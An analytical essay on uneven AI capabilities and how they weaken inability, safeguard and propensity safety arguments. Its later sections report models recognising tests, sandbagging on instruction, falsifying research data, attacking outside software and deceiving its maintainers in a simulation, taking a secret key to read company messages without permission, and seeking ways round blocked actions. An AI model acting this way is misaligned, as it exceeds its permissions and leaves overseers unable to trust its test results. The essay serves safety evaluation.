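ClockBench is one of a family of tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. A new set of easy tasks that models already pass would attract little attention. Developers of combined indices also drop tests that models have mastered, as Artificial Analysis did with GPQA Diamond in September 2026. Someone who looks only at current benchmarks will therefore see severe weaknesses in every generation, whether or not such weaknesses are becoming rarer.

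New benchmarks are poor evidence of how common models' weak spots are, because designers search for failures to test. Suppose models are far worse than people at 50 of 1,000 everyday skills, and a designer publishes a test of one of them. A year later models are far worse at only 25, and another designer publishes a test of one of those. Both tests show the same large gap although the number of weak spots has halved, so a hard new test doesn't show that unevenness has failed to narrow.

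But the gaps are real even though designers select for them, because a designer can't find a task on which models trail people by 40 points unless one exists. Humanity's Sixth Sense has 522 questions, which is more than a handful of tricks. The best scores soon after release give no clear sign that designers are running out of tasks on which models do poorly: 13.3% on ClockBench in September 2025, 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, 10.6% on ActiveVision in July and 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense in October. The tests differ too much for the higher last score to establish a trend.

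Following the same test over time avoids the problem of changing selection. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2, ClockBench and the furniture photos rose by 37 to 92 points. But this method has the opposite bias. Developers have a reason to train on a weakness once it is well known, so published weak spots probably close faster than those nobody has named. Scores on a test chosen for its failures also tend to rise afterwards because some failures were bad luck, though luck can't account for gains this large.

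The choice of tests also affects comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index twice within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's release. Although the models stayed the same, Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Astra shrank from 66–61 to 57–55 after the first revision and disappeared after the second.

A better design would draw tasks at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a database of work activities, and test each generation of models on them with private questions. Artificial Analysis has raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 45%. That makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it doesn't make the tests representative of what people do.

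### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives several reasons to expect unevenness to last, besides the difficulty of grading some kinds of work. One is that some jobs depend on context that nobody can paste into a prompt, whereas a code base is already text. Toner describes a colleague who manages the finances of their policy research centre at Georgetown University through several awkward university systems. Some of the guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception.

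Toner also expects models to lag wherever someone is trying to make them fail, as in military work or services open to the public. A research team that uses a model for its own experiments has no such opponent. Physical work is another obstacle, even in jobs that seem purely intellectual. A senior scientist could advise a laboratory over a video call, but the advice would draw on decades of building and adjusting equipment by hand.

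Clock reading has none of these obstacles. The picture fits in a prompt, nobody is trying to deceive the model, and a program can check the answer. Toner's account would therefore predict both the rapid progress on ClockBench and the robots' failures with laundry. The low counting scores on HumanSightBench remain an exception.

Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. She compares the period before that to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature evens out in the end but intense hot and cold patches last well into the process. The order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, could matter more than the final state.

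Mollick's descriptions of "Jagged AGI" suggest that the gaps have moved. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he applied the phrase to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to tell where they worked. In November 2026, he thought the gaps lay in taste and judgment, based on trials such as one in One Useful Thing. In that trial, he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

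At least one of the failures he describes can be checked with a yes-or-no question and is not a matter of taste. He told the model to preregister a study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. The model never did so, and it wrote some of its plans after earlier results were in. The boundary between simple errors and poor judgment may therefore be less clear than his summary implies.

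Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* goes further, arguing that models have mastered problems with clear answers but judge vague ones, such as how to live well, as badly as they did in 2022. The essay also claims that tests measure only the ability to solve problems with clear answers. If so, the claim that models' judgment of vague problems hasn't improved is hard to test, and it rests on one writer's reading of AI prose. Mollick's impressions are no more systematic, but his examples involve open-ended work that he would not have expected from earlier models.

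Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a more technical reason for doubt. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports his argument that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there is no easy fix. If he is right, training could remove one weakness after another without removing the tendency to have them, much as extra practice in the clock study did not carry over to new clocks.

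The opposing view is that a sufficiently general system would fix its own weaknesses. As Toner describes the argument, every weakness is a research problem, so once AI can automate AI research, it can find its weak spots, produce the training data needed to fix them, and build a successor without them. Toner allows that the argument's supporters may be right. Mollick seems to take a change of this kind seriously, since he wonders "a bit anxiously" how long the present phase will last.

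This argument does not require a perfect system, because one that excels at programming could improve its own vision without first being able to see well. But research ability is itself uneven. The best systems in the 2026 AI Index scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers, yet outperformed human chemists on average on a set of chemistry questions. An automated researcher might make the fastest progress on skills it can already measure, while skills that require physical experiments or years of feedback lag behind.

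It would also have to detect its own failures. In the Auden project, Fable 5.2 used other agents to criticise every word and check the facts against the sources. Mollick found no major errors, but neither the model nor those agents detected that the course was dull.

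## Which abilities each safety argument depends on

If models stay uneven for some years, an evaluator needs to know which of their abilities each safety argument depends on. An inability argument depends on the skills a harm requires. A safeguard argument depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the defences. A propensity argument depends on whether the model behaves in tests as it would in ordinary use.

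### An inability argument from risk model to claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Its main claim is that a model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk if released. The template divides this claim into narrower ones until a test result can support each.

The developer starts with risk models, which describe how harm could come about in terms of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as an energy or water supply. The developer has to show that the AI model could not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of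 professional experience.

Developers can't test every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues ask for tests of at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated skills. They reason that if an AI model can't help with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Developers also can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so they have to watch for new kinds after release and be ready to take the model offline.

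The next step is to choose proxy tasks, since a developer can't test a model on a real power grid. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a deliberately flawed system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To set the pass marks, the developer would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search to help.

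The testers then try to get the model's best performance. For the most demanding risk models, they improve the prompts, add tools and train the model on solved examples until further effort brings little gain. If the model still scores below the apprentices' level, the developer concludes that it could not raise a non-expert to that level and that this risk model is therefore not a concern.

### Why failing an easier task proves less than it seems

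A proxy task is usually easier than a real attack. A capture-the-flag challenge, for example, is self-contained, and the solver normally knows that a solution exists. The argument therefore has to assume that a model that fails the easier task will also fail the harder one. Goemans and colleagues do not put it in those words, but they count proxy tasks as adequate only if failing them implies that the real risk is not a concern.

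The premise is reasonable for people but can fail for models. Someone who can't solve a beginner's security puzzle won't break into a power company, because both tasks draw on the same knowledge and the second needs much more of it. For a model, the order of difficulty can be different. Bhatia's small network solved almost every scrambled 15 puzzle but failed on a board one move from the solution. A tester who had used that board as a proxy would have concluded that the network couldn't solve the puzzle. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model at the hardest of Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games but only average at the easiest. Neither example involves a dangerous skill.

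A proxy can also contain an obstacle that the real task lacks. For example, a model with poor vision may fail a challenge that puts an essential clue in a picture, even though a real attack of the same kind might involve only text.

Setting the pass mark by testing people doesn't solve the problem. An apprentice's score on the challenges is a good guide to what that apprentice could do in a real network, because people who are good at some of the skills involved tend to be good at the others. But a model with a lower score might still be better than the apprentice at the skills that the challenges leave out.

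The size of the problem depends on how jagged the model is. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing the proxy requires an ability of 100 on some scale, the real attack requires 110, and a model's ability on the proxy is 95. If its ability were the same on both tasks, it would be 15 points short of the real attack. In a jagged model the two abilities differ by an amount that the testers can't see. If that difference is normally distributed with a mean of zero, the model has about a 0.1% chance of being able to carry out the attack when the standard deviation is 5 points, and a 16% chance when it is 15. The model fails the proxy in both cases, but that result can support a safety case only in the first. The claims in the template are either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions should attach probabilities to them.

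A developer can partly test the premise, for example by checking whether earlier models that failed the proxy also failed a realistic simulation of the attack. Goemans and colleagues mention a related method, checking how well evaluators can forecast a model's results in conditions they have not yet tested. If the forecasts are poor, evaluators have little basis for concluding that a model that fails the proxy would also fail at the real attack.

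Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly. Jaggedness makes this easier, even without any intention to mislead, because a highly capable model will still fail some tasks that look relevant. Outside experts should therefore help choose the tasks.

### The weakest skill an attack needs

Most serious attacks require several skills together. Suppose an attack needs all three of its skills at level 140, and a model has them at 150, 148 and 120. The model can't carry out the attack because its third skill is 20 points short, even though its average of 139 makes it look almost dangerous.

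The margin is therefore the largest shortfall in any required skill:

$$M=\max_k\,(r_k-c_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the level of skill $k$ that the attack requires and $c_k$ is the model's level. The inability argument holds while $M$ is above zero.

| Model | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 1 |
| Jagged model | 150 | 148 | 120 | 139 | 20 |
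| Jagged model with a tool for skill 3 | 150 | 148 | 142 | 147 | −2 |

The smooth and jagged models have the same average, but a one-point general improvement would make the smooth model dangerous and leave the jagged one 19 points short. An average can also understate the danger if it includes skills that the attack doesn't need. A model that scores 150, 148 and 141 in the three required skills and 60 in clock reading averages only 125, even though it meets every requirement.

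The jagged model's 20-point margin would last two years if every skill improved by 10 points a year, but a change aimed at the third skill could remove it at once. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a few thousand examples were enough to fix a small model's weakness at logic problems. A tool can have a similar effect without any training, just as text descriptions of the images removed most of GPT-5's trouble with the box search.

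A human partner can also supply the missing skill, which undermines the template's other shortcut, testing only the easiest risk models. Suppose a novice has all three skills at level 60. The model is better at all three, so the pair still has only 120 in the third skill, and the developer's test finds no danger. A more experienced attacker with levels of 130, 130 and 145 could not carry out the attack alone either, but with the model would have 150, 148 and 145, which is enough. The most worrying user of a jagged model may be someone who is strong where the model is weak, and a developer who tests it only with novices won't find that combination.

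Goemans and colleagues partly address this with a list of attackers that runs from non-technical novices to well-resourced states. They point out that a skilled user could build software around the model that makes it more capable, and that a state might have private training data that the evaluators lack. When a model's abilities are uneven, evaluators have reason to work through that list instead of stopping at the easiest case.

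The rule that every skill must reach its required level is too strict in some cases. A strong programmer with poor arithmetic can write a program to do the sums, so one strength can make up for a weakness. There may also be more than one way to reach the same target. If a second route needs only the first two skills, at levels 155 and 152, the jagged model is 5 points short on one and 4 on the other. Its true margin is then the smaller of the two routes' margins:

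$$M=\min_{\text{routes}}\ \max_k\,(r_k-c_k)=\min(20,\,5)=5$$

A developer whose safety case relies on an AI being weak at one skill therefore has to show that every feasible route to harm requires that skill, and that neither a tool nor a partner can supply it.

### How safeguards can recover

An inability argument normally gets weaker as the model improves. Developers can try to reverse this by removing the model's dangerous knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's plans, describes this as technically elusive so far. The other option is to make the real attack harder. The paper suggests using AI to patch flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, which would raise the capability levels an attack requires instead of lowering the model's.

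A safeguard argument depends on how far a safeguard's strength exceeds attackers' ability to get round it. Suppose a filter's strength is 100 and the best attacker's ability is 90, so the margin is 10. If the attacker gains 15 points with the help of a better model, the safeguard fails. If the developer raises the filter's strength to 120, the argument holds again with a margin of 15, although the model is now more dangerous. The developer can also limit access to vetted users. These repairs are possible only while the developer controls the model. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, because anyone can copy it.

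Developers assess safeguards mainly by attacking them. Shah and colleagues describe testers trying to cause a harmless stand-in for the real harm while all the protections are active. The same exercise with the protections switched off tests the inability argument. Even if the testers fail, a real attacker might still succeed by putting in far more effort, so the testers get advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings. Shah and colleagues also want the testers to be independent of the people who built the defences, who may miss the same weaknesses in testing that they missed when building.

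This is another argument from an easier task to a harder one. If testers with every advantage can't get through, an attacker without those advantages shouldn't either. When the testers are people, this inference is stronger than the one drawn from a model failing a hacking challenge, because people's skills follow the human pattern. It is weaker when an AI model does the attacking, since it may fail with one approach and succeed with another that looks no easier.

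OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated and human testing. In one evaluation, models receive a fixed set of adversarial prompts, half of them from an attacking system that OpenAI kept out of training. This checks whether a model has learned to resist attacks in general or only those it was trained on. In another evaluation, the attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns and has a fixed number of attempts, all of which the model must resist to pass.

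If each attempt to get past a safeguard had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. Still, an average success rate for single attempts can make a safeguard seem much stronger than it would be against a persistent attacker.

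Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on both evaluations. The fixed-prompt comparison favours Astra because the attacking systems had designed those prompts to defeat the earlier models. The evaluations also leave out the separate filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so they measure only one layer of protection. Shah and colleagues say that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that turning this measurement into an estimate of overall risk needs more research.

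Like capabilities, safeguards can be uneven. An attacker needs every skill the attack requires but may need only one gap in a filter, so a filter that is excellent with text but poor with images is only as good as its performance on images. Several layers of protection help if their gaps are in different places. OpenAI separately tests harmful requests that combine text and images, which is a sensible way to look for such a gap.

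Protection against users and protection against the model itself can also change in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues expect more capable AI to improve monitoring of a model's conduct, since a better model can also be a better monitor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that although Astra is much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to misconduct. A single judgment about whether the safeguards had improved would therefore be misleading.

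### Why propensity depends on behaviour under test

The main evidence for a propensity argument is good behaviour in tests, so the argument depends on the model behaving similarly when it is not being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine the argument because the model may behave well only during tests, as a driver may slow down only for speed cameras.

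To recognise a test, a model has to know what tests look like and notice details that don't fit the story, such as an email address at a company that doesn't exist. Ordinary training could improve both abilities, and there is direct evidence that it has. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before the model had any safety training. In samples from alignment tests, the model recognised the test in its written reasoning 2% of the time at the start and 20.6% by the end.

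OpenAI had not trained the model on tests of that kind. The rate stayed at zero on ordinary capability tests, so the model had not simply begun to mention alignment tests everywhere. But a broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and not only about the task. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the increase, since metagaming rose steadily in one of the tests while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

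Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about the grader helps a model get a high reward on many different tasks. If so, training that makes a model better at programming will also tend to make its good behaviour in tests less informative. The detailed evidence comes from one training run, although they report that more recent runs show a similar increase in metagaming.

More evaluation awareness did not reliably make the model behave better. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its earlier answers, it reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started. In the finished version of o3, recognising a test affected how often the model misbehaved. Evaluation awareness therefore makes the results harder to interpret, but does not always change them in the same direction.

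Newer models mention tests more often:

| Model | Setting | Share of samples that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| o3, start of the studied training | Alignment tests | 2% |
| o3, end of the studied training | Alignment tests | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
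| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% |

Only figures from the same setting are directly comparable. Astra had a higher rate than the earlier model in both settings with results for Astra.

Apollo Research's tests of Astra show the effect on the propensity argument. In one test, a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, according to OpenAI, Apollo Research believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested and because the testing lasted only three days.

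OpenAI's simulation of coding work provides better evidence. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given to coding models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. Another model imitated the software tools' responses. To check realism, OpenAI showed a judging model pairs of endings and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

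That exclusion works only when a model puts its awareness into words. Transformer, a news site, points out that Astra verbalises less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, so the true rate may be higher than the measured rate. Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model is significant and "not always verbalized".

Test awareness is a more serious problem when the model doesn't mention it. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs that represent ordinary use, its true rate of misconduct is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it mentions a test in half of the runs and the evaluator discards those, the limit rises only to 0.6%. But if the model recognised the test in the other 500 runs without mentioning it, those runs set no limit on how often it would misbehave when it doesn't think it is being tested.

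Researchers have two ways to reduce this uncertainty. One is to look inside the model. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. This modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on other tests. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in ordinary use than in tests. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would also check in ordinary use. Zvi says it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right.

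The other way is to make tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a testing setup whose records no tested model could reliably distinguish from those of real use, as Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They still list evaluation awareness as a limitation. Future models may be able to tell the difference, so a developer would have to keep improving the tests, just as it has to keep improving its filters.

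The trend among Anthropic's models is less clear. Anthropic reports that mentions of being tested are significantly more frequent in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour but thought the trend worth watching. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, one measure of that model's evaluation awareness was higher than in recent models and another was lower.

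### When recognising a test makes a model look worse

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked external software projects unrelated to its task. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, sometimes correctly identifying flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that its targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

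But a model can mistake a real environment for a simulated one. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their authorised targets. A model that behaves badly only in environments it classifies as simulated is safe only if it classifies them correctly. The propensity argument then depends on the model's ability to tell a test from the real world, and a model that is poor at this could be more dangerous than one that is good at it.

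A test that finds no misconduct is also hard to interpret. OpenAI gave models almost impossible hacking challenges and placed an easier but unauthorised target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. In its reasoning, Astra also often considered whether the challenge was intentionally impossible.

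### Why inability arguments need an honest model

An inability argument also relies on how the model behaves under test, because it assumes that the model tried. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. In 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it, and they considered it less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse. Their main check is to train the model on solved examples, which should bring out an ability it is hiding. They acknowledge that this can fail if the examples are poor or if the model doesn't generalise from them to new problems.

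The first part of that judgment is out of date. OpenAI found that, when instructed to, Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that it does so without being told to. But a developer who now makes an inability argument has to give some reason to believe that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, and part of that reason will be evidence about its propensity to do so.

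In August 2024, AISI wrote that arguments from capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. Such arguments are no longer enough by themselves if a model can deliberately underperform on the tests. To fail only in tests, a model must be able to recognise them. This ability, called evaluation awareness, could undermine two kinds of safety argument at once, because it can weaken both the evidence that a model is unable to cause harm and the evidence that it is not inclined to.

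### Whether a narrow specialist is safer

Morris and colleagues make two claims about jagged models that seem to conflict. They suggest that a very jagged model would need people to fill the gaps in its abilities, and that because those people could also supervise it, a loss of control would be less likely than with a smooth model. They also describe a "Golem Problem", in which a model with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense might follow its instructions literally and fail to foresee the consequences.

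Both claims can be true because they concern different harms. The first is about a model that carries out a long plan by itself, and the second is about accidents and misuse. Tests of recent models provide some evidence on both, but none were designed to compare jagged models with smooth ones.

AISI's hacking simulation counts against a simple version of the first claim. Astra is a jagged model that is poor at counting objects, but in the simulated attacks it combined programming with deception of the software's maintainers, sometimes making honest contributions first to gain their trust. Its poor counting didn't hold it back because the plan didn't require counting. A model needs only the particular skills its plan requires, and a jaggedness index calculated over all its abilities doesn't measure whether it has them. Because other language models simulated the outside world, the test shows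 what Astra attempted but not whether the attacks would have worked.

The first claim also depends on people noticing when something goes wrong. But Morris and colleagues warn elsewhere in the same paper that users who see a model's exceptional strengths may overestimate its weaker abilities. The Boston consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand task did worse than those who worked without it. A person who fills the gaps in a model's abilities may therefore supervise it less carefully than the claim assumes.

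The second claim has more support. OpenAI attributes misconduct in coding work in general to overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages without asking permission. A skilled programmer with poor judgment might do the same. In AISI's simulation, stating more explicitly that the internet was off limits reduced the rate of attacks on outside targets from 12% to 0.4%, as one would expect if the model follows explicit rules much better than implied ones.

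But a lack of common sense doesn't explain every failure. AISI closely examined a set of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds. In every one, Astra's reasoning addressed what the task permitted, but it often went out of bounds anyway. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that when the model takes reckless actions for a user, it recognises them as transgressive. In these cases the models seem to have had the relevant understanding but did not act on it. That is a failure of propensity, which better judgment of what people want would not necessarily correct.

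More capable models don't always behave worse, though. In another OpenAI test, models met a warning or a blocked action while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI had changed its training to improve behaviour in such situations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of greater capability.

On balance, a model's narrowness protects against a particular harm only while the model lacks a skill that the harm requires. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model probably needs some minimum of memory and planning before its strengths can do much damage. Jaggedness may well make a model safer below that level, but above it, poor judgment is itself a hazard and no longer much of a barrier to harm.

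This makes it hard for developers to choose which weaknesses to fix. A model that understands its situation better should cause fewer accidents of the kind the Golem Problem describes. But it may also be better at following a plan through unfamiliar circumstances and at noticing when it is being tested. If so, a single improvement could make the model behave better while weakening the developer's evidence that it behaves well and removing one reason to think it couldn't do harm.

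## Predicting the order and timing of failure

An evaluator who accepts two safety arguments today will want to know which is likely to fail first, and when. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to answer this for a real safety case, but a simple model with invented margins and uncertainties illustrates which of them matter.

### A model of failure dates

Suppose each argument depends on one ability. (If an attack needs several skills, this is the skill that falls furthest short.) The AI's level in that ability is its general capability $g(t)$, which rises over time, plus a deviation $u_i$ peculiar to the ability behind argument $i$. The argument holds while

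$$g(t)+u_i<c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the limit at which it stops holding. If general capability starts at $g_0$ and rises at a steady rate $r$, the argument fails at time

$$T_i=\frac{c_i-g_0-u_i}{r}$$

The evaluator does not know $u_i$ exactly. If the best estimate of it is $\hat{u}_i$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the margin is $m_i=c_i-g_0-\hat{u}_i$, and the failure date has

$$\text{expected value}=\frac{m_i}{r}\qquad\qquad\text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sigma_i}{r}$$

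The illustration measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The illustration assumes 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month.

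Suppose the inability argument has a margin of 10 points, the safeguard argument has a margin of 16 points, and their deviations are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| | Inability argument | Safeguard argument |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10 points | 16 points |
| Expected failure at 15 points a year | 8 months | 12.8 months |
| Standard deviation | 4 months | 4 months |
| Expected failure at 30 points a year | 4 months | 6.4 months |
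| Standard deviation | 2 months | 2 months |

The safeguard argument will fail first if its deviation turns out at least 6 points worse, relative to the estimates, than that of the inability argument. The difference between two independent deviations has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{2}$, or 7.1 points. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the probability of this reversal is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{6}{7.1}\right)\approx 0.20$$

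where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. So even with a gap of almost five months between the expected dates, the evaluator would have the order wrong about one time in five.

Doubling the growth rate would halve the time to each failure, but the chance of a reversal would still be 20%, because that calculation does not depend on the growth rate. An evaluator can therefore have a reasonable idea of the order despite being quite wrong about the pace of AI progress, and knowing the pace well would not reduce the chance of getting the order wrong.

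### What the model implies about one ability or several

One shared capability doesn't mean the arguments will fail at the same time, as an earlier example showed. The two arguments here have different limits, so they would fail 4.8 months apart even if both deviations were zero.

Arguments that depend on separate abilities also do not necessarily fail independently. In the example the deviations are unrelated, yet both arguments can fail early if general capability rises quickly. The chance that both will have failed by month 8 is 6% if general capability rises by 15 points a year and 77% if it rises by 30.

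Growth has in fact sped up by about this much. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. An evaluator who relied on the earlier rate would have overestimated how long both arguments would last, expecting 15 and 24 months instead of 8 and 12.8.

Even without another acceleration, the rate is uncertain. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. At 13 points a year, the inability argument would be expected to fail in 9.2 months and the safeguard argument in 14.8; at 18, in 6.7 and 10.7. The starting point is also uncertain, since Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 on Epoch AI's list has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of 3 points would move both dates by about two and a half months.

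### Where a real safety case would differ

A safety case covers a particular model, so a developer sees progress in steps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 twelve days later. They score 157.7 and 162.5 on the same list, a difference equal to nearly four months of average progress. One step of that size could make two arguments fail at once if their limits were 3 points apart, although the model of smooth progress would predict failures more than two months apart.

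The limits can also move. A developer who keeps strengthening a filter raises $c_i$, so the margin shrinks at the rate of capability growth minus the rate at which the limit rises. If capability rises by 15 points a year and the safeguard limit by 5, the safeguard's 16-point margin shrinks by 10 points a year and lasts 19.2 months. If capability growth then doubles to 30 points a year, the margin shrinks by 25 points a year and lasts 7.7 months. The time to failure falls by more than half because the limit still rises by only 5 points a year.

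Faster growth can then also change the order. Suppose the safeguard argument has a margin of only 8 points but its limit still rises by 5 points a year. At the usual growth rate, it should fail after 9.6 months, later than the inability argument, which should fail after 8. If growth doubles, it should fail after 3.8 months, slightly before the inability argument at 4. An evaluator who planned for safeguards to outlast the inability argument would therefore have made an unstated assumption about the pace of progress.

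Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scores models separately in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general index, so a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 would have a deviation of +5 in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude's relative strength in software has lasted through most generations, but its weakness in mathematics had shrunk to within 1 point by Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

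These scores would help to estimate $\hat{u}_i$, but the method makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index. It therefore can't show whether cyber skills, for example, are growing faster than the rest. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity tests (Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a cyber score), so its growth rate of 15 points a year is weak evidence about how fast a margin against cyberattacks is shrinking.

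The formula fits propensity least well. It assumes that more capability always brings an argument closer to failure, but a more capable model may behave better, as GPT-6 Astra did in several of OpenAI's tests. An evaluator could apply the formula to a model's ability to recognise a test, but not to its tendency to misbehave.

### How often two arguments fail together

A safety case with two arguments protects against harm as long as at least one holds. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing within a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If one cause always makes both fail together, the chance is still 10%, and the second argument adds no protection.

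For cases in between, we can assume that each argument fails when a normally distributed quantity passes its limit, and that these quantities are correlated.

| Relationship between the arguments | Chance that two both fail | Chance that three all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | about 3% | about 1.6% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

With three arguments, even a moderate correlation makes complete failure about 16 times as likely as independence would suggest.

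In the failure-date model, the correlation comes from uncertainty about general growth. If an evaluator's forecast of $g$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ and each deviation has a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$, the correlation between two arguments is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

The correlation is 0.5 when the two sources of uncertainty are equally large. Two arguments that depend on quite different abilities can therefore have this correlation simply because nobody knows how fast AI will improve over the year.

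The correlation also affects how likely one argument is to fail once the other has failed. If the failures are independent, the remaining argument still has a 10% chance of failing within the year. At a correlation of 0.5, its chance rises to about 32%. A developer whose inability argument fails, and who keeps the same estimate for the safeguards, is assuming that the two failures are independent.

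### Why benchmark correlations are the wrong ones

The joint failure probability in a safety case depends on the correlation between errors in an evaluator's forecasts for one future model. Correlations between benchmark scores don't measure this, because they describe how similarly benchmarks rank many released models. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks, which would give a joint failure probability of about 5.5% if it were used instead.

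Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from progress over time, which a good forecast already includes. In the earlier example of unrelated coding and vision scores, an evaluator who correctly predicted the improvement between generations would make uncorrelated errors. Using the overall correlation of 0.9 would greatly overstate the chance of joint failure.

Shared causes that benchmark scores don't capture could also make failures highly correlated, even if the abilities involved were unrelated. Examples include evaluation awareness, theft of the model's weights, and a fault in the developer's testing software that makes several unsound arguments look sound.

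The correct figure could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark correlation. An evaluator would do better to give a range, or at least to report the joint risk for no overlap and for complete overlap.

### What engineers learned from arguments with several legs

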